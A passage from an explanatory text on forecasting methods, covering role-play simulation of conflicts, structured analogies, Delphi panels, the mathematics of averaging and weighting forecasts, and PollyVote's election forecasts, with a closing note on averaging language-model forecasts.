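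Green ran 105 simulations with students, and 62 percent ended in the decision that the real parties had made. The role-players were more accurate than the unaided experts and the game theorists on all eight conflicts. The most common decision in the simulations was correct for seven of the eight, compared with three for the most common forecast among game theorists. Audiences had expected game theorists to do better, typically guessing 50 percent accuracy for them and 40 percent for simulated interaction.

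Simulated interaction cut the share of wrong forecasts from 68 percent with unaided expert judgment to 38 percent. That is a reduction of 44 percent, about twice the gain from structured analogies. Armstrong and Green reported a reduction of 57 percent, which is again more than these figures support.

Green and Armstrong think that people forecast conflicts poorly with unaided judgment because the parties act and react many times, and change as they do so. Role-players act out some of those reactions instead of having to imagine them. Thinking about the roles is apparently not enough. Armstrong and Green cite a test in which people who considered each party's role without acting it out made forecasts no better than those from unaided judgment.

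A client may not believe the result. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) describes how executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played their competitors before a change in the market. The simulated behavior was so unlike what the executives expected that they ignored it. A company manager later said that the exercise had "foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost."

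Simulated interaction also takes a lot of people. The 105 simulations used 492 participants, so ten simulations of one conflict would need nearly 50. The method makes most sense when a few parties will settle an important matter by dealing with each other and the forecaster can describe their positions. Structured analogies needs fewer people, but they must know relevant past cases. It can also be used when there is no interaction to act out, such as when thousands of people will each decide whether to buy a product.

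### Doubts about the eight conflicts

Eight conflicts are too few to establish how accurate experts are in general. Without the nurses' strike, the unaided experts' average would fall from 32 to 26 percent, and without the takeover it would rise to 37 percent. The choice of cases had already changed one conclusion of the 2002 study, which covered six situations. Across all six, game theorists were right 37 percent of the time and unaided students 28 percent. Armstrong then excluded a drug policy case because, as described, it involved no interaction between parties. On the other five, the game theorists' lead shrank to one percentage point, 28 to 27.

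Some game theorists and forecasters replied that the conflicts might not suit game theory. Green responded by adding three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict in published work. The game theorists did better on these, with 39 percent correct, but simulated interaction reached 63 percent. Green accepts that eight conflicts is a small sample and that nobody can show they are typical. He also found no sign that the game theorists had built formal models, so the experiment tested their judgment more than game theory.

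The cases may also be unusually surprising. Several came from newspapers, magazines and a television documentary, which tend to cover unusual events. Experts did worse than chance on three of the eight, as they would if the parties had done something that informed people thought unlikely. In Green's comparison, simulated interaction reduced errors by similar amounts in the conflicts that game theorists found easy and those they found hard (49 and 45 percent). This result supports the ranking of the methods, but does not show that experts would do as badly on ordinary disputes.

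The disguises are a more serious problem for the claim about expertise. Researchers who use past conflicts have to hide the parties' identities, or people may remember what happened. Green took care to keep the descriptions accurate, and checked his version of the investment dispute, which came from British Steel, with a professor who had worked for one of the managers involved. But a specialist on Iraq and Syria who reads about two unnamed countries cannot use what they know about the two governments. The results therefore apply to experts who know a type of conflict, and are little evidence about people who know the actual parties.

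The experts also chose which conflicts to forecast, which should have helped them, since they could skip any they felt unsure about. Green and Armstrong could not control how long the experts spent, so some may have hurried. Among the game theorists, at least, those who spent 40 minutes or more on a forecast were no more accurate than those who spent less.

For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers drew up the list of possible decisions after the conflict was over. Someone forecasting a live dispute lacks that hindsight and might leave out the decision that the parties eventually make. The researchers' lists were still imperfect. Green asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, from 0 to 10, with 10 for an option that matched what had happened. In three of the conflicts, no option got a 10 from most of the raters. Simulated interaction averaged 6.6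 on this scale, game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1, so the ranking stays the same when inexact forecasts get partial credit.

Nearly all this evidence comes from Green and Armstrong. Armstrong supplied three of the conflicts, and in *Assessing Game Theory* (2002) he recounts telling Green that the 2002 study would be published if Green responded reasonably to reviewers' concerns. Green rated his own study against 32 of Armstrong's principles and found it did well on 28, and Armstrong agreed. Green published details of his materials and ratings, so other researchers could repeat the work, but the findings would be stronger if a separate team had repeated it.

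### Tests on films, investments and government programs

In 2015 the forecasting researcher Kostas Nikolopoulos and colleagues used structured analogies to forecast how people would respond to two government programs. One encouraged university students to buy laptops, and the other offered parents a certificate in internet safety. According to Armstrong and Green, the forecasts had errors 8 percent smaller than those from unaided judgment. That is a much weaker result than the one for conflicts.

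The strongest result came from the film industry, where Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) tested a related method for forecasting box office revenue in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*. As Armstrong and Green describe it, raters chose similar films from a database and rated their similarity to each of 19 unreleased films. The researchers then adjusted the forecasts for advertising and for whether the film was a sequel. The errors were less than half those of regression models, which estimate revenue from statistical relationships in past data. This shows that analogies can beat statistical models when there is a good record of past cases, but the study did not measure how much they improve on an expert's own judgment.

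Armstrong and Green combined these studies with the conflict experiment and reported an average error reduction of about 40 percent across ten tests. They appear to have counted each conflict as a test, so the average depends mostly on the 41 percent figure for the conflicts. Averaging 41 percent for each of the eight conflicts, 50 percent for the films and 8 percent for the government programs gives 39 percent. Using the overall figure of 21 percent for the conflicts instead lowers the average to about 23 percent.

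Lovallo and colleagues also studied private-equity investments, in which funds buy stakes in companies. Forecasts improved when based on a whole class of similar cases instead of a few the decision maker already knew. An expert using structured analogies could easily stop after two or three familiar cases, and the procedure then uses only the closest one. A forecaster with access to records should therefore search them for more cases and check how often each outcome occurred. If the experts' closest cases point to an outcome that was rare in the wider group, the experts should explain how the present case differs from most of that group before anyone relies on the forecast.

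## Pooling several people's forecasts

Structured analogies pools the answers of about ten experts and uses the most common one as the forecast. Forecasters can also pool other kinds of judgment by bringing experts together in a meeting, surveying them once, or using Delphi. Delphi is an anonymous survey with two or more rounds, and between rounds the experts see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons. It has beaten meetings in most of the few experiments that compared them, but the case for simply averaging separate forecasts is stronger than the case for Delphi.

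In *How to Make Better Forecasts and Decisions*, Armstrong rejected face-to-face meetings as a way to get forecasts from a group. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) lists some of the reasons. Junior or less confident people keep quiet about their doubts, dominant people have too much influence, and groups in a hurry to decide follow a single line of thought. A one-off survey avoids these pressures, but participants don't learn what the others know. Delphi lets experts exchange information without meeting.

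### How to run a Delphi

*Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups* (Green, Armstrong and Graefe, 2007) recommends a panel of 5 to 20 experts. An administrator sends them all the same questions, and each expert privately gives a forecast and the reasons for it. The administrator then sends everyone an anonymous summary and asks for new forecasts. Armstrong and Green advise repeating this until the forecasts change little, usually after two or three rounds. The final forecast is the median (the middle answer) for a number, or the most common answer for a choice between outcomes.

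Suppose a museum asks five people how many visitors it will have next year, and they answer 80,000, 90,000, 100,000, 120,000 and 300,000. The person who said 300,000 explains that a train station will open next door. The person who said 120,000 mentions that the station will not open until November. After reading this, the five people answer 90,000, 95,000, 105,000, 120,000 and 180,000. The forecast is the median, 105,000. The mean would be 118,000, because one answer is still much higher than the rest.

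Anonymity lets a junior employee contradict a senior one. Sharing reasons spreads information that only one person has, such as the station's opening date, and the second round lets the others use it. The median keeps one careless or dishonest answer from moving the result very far. OTexts' *The Delphi method* points out that a poor administrator can spoil the exercise, because the experts never meet and depend on the administrator to pass on important information.

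Delphi can't supply knowledge that nobody on the panel has. Green and colleagues warn that if the panel is misinformed, Delphi will only add confidence to ignorance. They describe a Delphi study of economic growth in which most participants thought support for higher education helped growth and a small minority thought it did harm. The study's administrator should have looked for the answer in published research. For the same reason, Green and colleagues do not expect Delphi to help with conflicts like those in the previous section, where individual experts did little better than chance.

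### Delphi's record against meetings and surveys

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi for Armstrong's 2001 handbook. Armstrong and Green report that Delphi was more accurate than traditional meetings in five of eight studies, about as accurate in two and less accurate in one. They also report that it was more accurate than one-off expert surveys in 12 of 16 studies, tied in two and less accurate in two.

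Delphi's advantage over surveys is much better supported than its advantage over meetings. If Delphi and meetings were equally accurate, Delphi would still win at least five out of six studies (leaving out ties) about 11 percent of the time. Against equally accurate surveys, it would win at least 12 out of 14 less than 1 percent of the time. Graefe and Armstrong dropped two of the studies of meetings because those studies did not measure accuracy on numerical questions, which left Delphi with three wins, one loss and two ties.

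A count of wins does not show how much accuracy Delphi adds, or whether the gain is worth the extra rounds. A method could win five studies by 1 percent each and lose the sixth by 50 percent. The count also gives a small study as much weight as a large one. According to *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, the few studies that test Delphi often do not describe the relevant conditions, which makes it hard to tell when the method works. An earlier review by Rowe and Wright, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured group methods. Rowe and Wright also warned that laboratory versions of Delphi differ in important ways from the original idea.

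Armstrong and his colleagues used Delphi to forecast the 2004 US presidential election. From 2008 they dropped the second round and asked their experts for only one estimate per survey, because the experts had rarely changed their first ones. Election specialists can all see the same polls, so they may have had little to tell each other.

### An experiment with four group methods

Graefe and Armstrong compared Delphi with three other methods by randomly assigning 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania to 44 groups, 11 for each method. Every group answered ten questions, such as what percentage of Americans were 65 or older in 2000, given that the figure was 4.1 percent in 1900. In a nominal group, people write down estimates alone, discuss them in person and then write new estimates alone. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay more the higher the true answer is,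 and the final price is the group's estimate.

| Method | How the group reached its estimate | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Two anonymous written rounds | 5.62 |
| Nominal group | Private estimates before and after a discussion | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | Trading | 7.07 |
| Meeting | Open discussion | 7.21 |

Delphi's average error was 22 percent lower than that of meetings, but the overall differences between the four methods were not statistically significant. Delphi was significantly more accurate than meetings on two questions and significantly less accurate on none. Prediction markets were significantly less accurate than meetings on three questions and more accurate on none. Only Delphi significantly improved on the average of its members' first estimates, though the gain was modest.

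The experiment's conditions favored meetings. The students had no boss in the room to defer to, and they had much the same general knowledge, so they had little to learn from each other. Delphi might do better where one expert knows about rents and another about traffic. The questions were also about known facts, so the experiment has the same weakness as the early tests of decomposition. In a field experiment on long-term forecasting problems, *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* found that markets did as well as Delphi.

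The students liked nominal groups best and found prediction markets the hardest to use. Those in Delphi groups were the most confident in their group's answers, and those in meetings were the least confident. An organization that needs its staff to accept a forecast could reasonably choose nominal groups, which were almost as accurate as Delphi groups and more popular.

### Why averaging reduces error

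Combining means averaging forecasts from several people or methods by a rule fixed in advance. This reduces error because forecasts that are too high partly cancel those that are too low. Suppose the true value is 50 and two people forecast 40 and 70. Their errors are 10 and 20, so their average error is 15. The average of their forecasts is 55, which is off by 5.

For any set of forecasts, an exact formula gives the gain in terms of squared errors:

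squared error of the average = mean squared error of the forecasts − variance of the forecasts

The variance is the mean squared distance of the forecasts from their own average. Here the mean squared error is (100 + 400)/2 = 250. Both forecasts are 15 away from their average, so the variance is 225. The difference is 25, which is the square of the average forecast's error of 5.

Averaging helps less when both people err in the same direction, because their forecasts then differ less for the same size of error. With forecasts of 60 and 70, the errors are still 10 and 20, but the average forecast of 65 is off by 15. That equals the average of the two errors and is worse than the forecast of 60. The formula gives 250 − 25 = 225, which is 15 squared.

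The same is true of real forecasts. Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues (2013) give examples in *Combining Forecasts* from the 2012 US presidential election, in which Barack Obama won 52.0 percent of the two-party vote. One statistical model had forecast 50.6 percent and another 52.6 percent. Their typical error was 1.0 percentage point, but the average of the two forecasts was off by only 0.4. A third model had forecast 51.2 percent. Averaging that with the 50.6 percent forecast gave an error of 1.1 points, the same as their typical error, because both forecasts were too low.

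An average of two forecasts beats the better one only if they fall on opposite sides of the truth and the larger error is less than three times the smaller. If the errors are 10 and 40 on opposite sides, the average misses by 15, which is worse than the better forecast's 10. Disagreement is useful only when the forecasts are reasonably good. Adding a wild guess increases the variance among the forecasts but can increase their mean squared error even more.

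Voting on which outcome will occur can make a forecast less accurate, because wrong answers can't offset each other as numerical errors on opposite sides of the truth can. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 40 percent chance of being right. The majority will be right only 35 percent of the time. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, because the formula applies to them as it does to other numbers.

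### Armstrong's rules and the 30 comparisons

Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, advised using at least five forecasts where possible, from methods and data that differ as much as possible. A forecast from structured analogies could be one of them. He recommended equal weights as a starting point, and a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging the rest. The forecaster should choose the rule before seeing the forecasts, so that people can't give the most weight to the forecast they like.

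The advice to use different methods has good support. Roy Batchelor and Pami Dua studied forecasts by 22 economists. When they paired forecasts of national output from economists with the most similar theories, averaging reduced the error by 11 percent, compared with 23 percent for economists with the most different theories. When they paired economists by forecasting method instead, the reductions were 2 percent for the most similar methods and 21 percent for the most different.

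Armstrong found 30 comparisons of an equally weighted average of forecasts with the typical forecast in it. Averaging reduced error by a mean of 12.5 percent, with gains from 3 to 24 percent. Armstrong noted that averaging always helped, but for numerical forecasts arithmetic largely guarantees this, since the average can't do worse than the typical forecast. The useful evidence is therefore the size of the gain. The 12.5 percent figure is only a rough guide to it, because Armstrong used the comparison closest to his recommended practice when a study reported several, and he mixed different measures of error. For example, one reduction of 16.4 percent was in squared error, which is equivalent to only about 9 percent after taking the square root.

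An average of several forecasts can be more accurate than the typical forecast but less accurate than the best one. One study in Armstrong's review averaged three surveys of companies' plans to invest in plant and equipment. The surveys had average errors of 1.9, 2.7 and 3.05 percent. Averaging all three reduced the typical error by 20 percent, to about 2.0 percent, slightly worse than the best survey. A forecaster had a good reason to prefer that survey in advance, because it covered 13,000 firms and the others fewer than 1,000 each. In another study, a theater manager's attendance forecasts had an average error of 34.8 percent and a statistical model's had 31.2 percent. Averaging the two sets of forecasts reduced the error to 28.9 percent.

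### Averaging election forecasts

Armstrong and the political scientists Alfred Cuzán and Randall Jones founded PollyVote in 2004 to test combined forecasts on US presidential elections. Graefe and colleagues applied its method to the six elections from 1992 to 2012. They averaged the forecasts within each of four groups (polls, statistical models, experts and the Iowa Electronic Markets, a prediction market), then averaged the four results. This kept a large group, such as the 22 models available in 2012, from outweighing the others.

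The table shows how much smaller PollyVote's errors were over the last 100 days of the campaigns. The second column compares PollyVote with a typical forecast from each group, and the third compares it with the group's combined forecast.

| Group | Reduction from a typical forecast | Reduction from the group's combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Polls | 59% | 27% |
| Statistical models | 58% | 34% |
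| Experts (2004 to 2012 only) | 55% | 49% |
| Iowa Electronic Markets | 16% | 7% |

The largest figure, the 59 percent reduction in error, overstates the benefit of averaging. Polls measure current opinion, so Graefe and colleagues first converted them into forecasts using the historical relationship between polls and results, and some of the reduction came from that conversion. The market was much harder to beat. PollyVote was more accurate in only three of the six elections, and much of its average gain came from a 75 percent reduction in 2012. The researchers published forecasts before the last three elections and calculated the earlier ones afterward.

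PollyVote did less well in 2024. Graefe (2024), in *The PollyVote Forecast for the 2024 US Presidential Election*, predicted that Kamala Harris would get 50.8 percent of the two-party vote. She got 49.19 percent, according to East Carolina University's *DR. LOCKERBIE’S 2024 PRESIDENTIAL ELECTION FORECAST*. The political scientist Brad Lockerbie had forecast 49.1 percent with a single model, the closest of the academic forecasts published in the same journal as Graefe's. With many models, one is likely to come very close, but it is hard to know beforehand which one.

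Forecasters who use equal weights must also decide what counts as a separate method. In 2016, PollyVote treated betting markets, experts and surveys of citizens' expectations as three of its six components, which together gave them half the total weight. PollyVote's *Evidence-based election forecasting since 2004* explains that the project later merged them into one group so they wouldn't have too much influence. In 2024 that group was one of four, so it had a quarter of the weight.

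### When to give some forecasts more weight

Giving a good forecaster and a poor one equal weight seems wasteful. Suppose two forecasts have unrelated errors and no tendency to be too high or too low, and their mean squared errors are 1 and 4. The best weights are inversely proportional to those figures, or 80 and 20 percent, and give an average with a mean squared error of 0.8. Equal weights give 1.25, which is worse than using the better forecast alone.

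Forecasters have to estimate the weights from past errors, and a short record can mislead them. In a study of 12 US economic forecasting services, those that ranked higher in 1971 tended to rank lower in 1972. In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 50 years of research and concluded that simple averages are hard to beat. In the M4 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods, an equally weighted average came third on yearly data. Their review also supports trimming, which Armstrong had called speculative in 2001. Later work found that trimmed means did well, particularly when forecasts varied widely.

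Weighting forecasters by their past accuracy helps in some fields. Armstrong cites a study of company earnings in which it lowered the average error from 56 to 52.8 percent. In a study of rainfall runoff, equal weights reduced error by 9.4 percent and weights based on past accuracy reduced it by 14.6 percent. As a compromise, he suggests averaging the estimated weights with equal ones, so 80 and 20 percent would become 65 and 35 percent.

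Before using unequal weights, a forecaster should check whether the people or methods that did best in one period also did best in the next. The Good Judgment Project's top forecasters did. The project gave more weight to people with better records, and its results support doing so when many past forecasts are available.

### Pushing an average towards 0 or 1

The Good Judgment Project also moved its average probabilities closer to 0 or 1, because an average can be too cautious when people have different evidence. Suppose two people both start at 50 percent, and each then learns a separate fact that raises their estimate to 70 percent. The average is 70 percent, but someone who knew both facts would be more confident. Each fact multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, so together they raise the odds from 1 to 5.4, which is a probability of 84 percent. If both people had learned the same fact,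 70 percent would be right.

The adjustment is therefore risky when forecasters share sources. On the version of the Brier score that sums the squared errors for both outcomes, moving from 70 to 84 percent improves the expected score by about 0.04 if the correct probability is 84 percent, and worsens it by the same amount if it is 70 percent. A forecaster should choose the size of the adjustment from earlier questions with known answers, and leave the average alone if there are too few. The project won its tournament, but it also trained its forecasters and put the best ones into teams, so we cannot tell from its win how much the adjustment helped.

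### Averaging forecasts from language models

Language models make it easy to collect many forecasts, but their errors may be too similar for averaging to help much. The 15 small models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested shared the same biases, which averaging would not remove. This supports Armstrong's advice to combine different methods and data, and suggests that five language models may count as fewer than five methods. Similarly, in an experiment that Graefe and colleagues describe, averaging one estimate from each of two people was generally more accurate than averaging four estimates from one person.

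Averaging within each source first, as PollyVote does, limits the influence of a source that contributes many forecasts. Suppose ten runs of a language model give an event an average probability of 20 percent, while an expert panel's forecast is 50 percent and a prediction market's is 35 percent. Treating these as 12 equal forecasts gives 24 percent, close to the language model's average. Averaging the three sources gives 35 percent.
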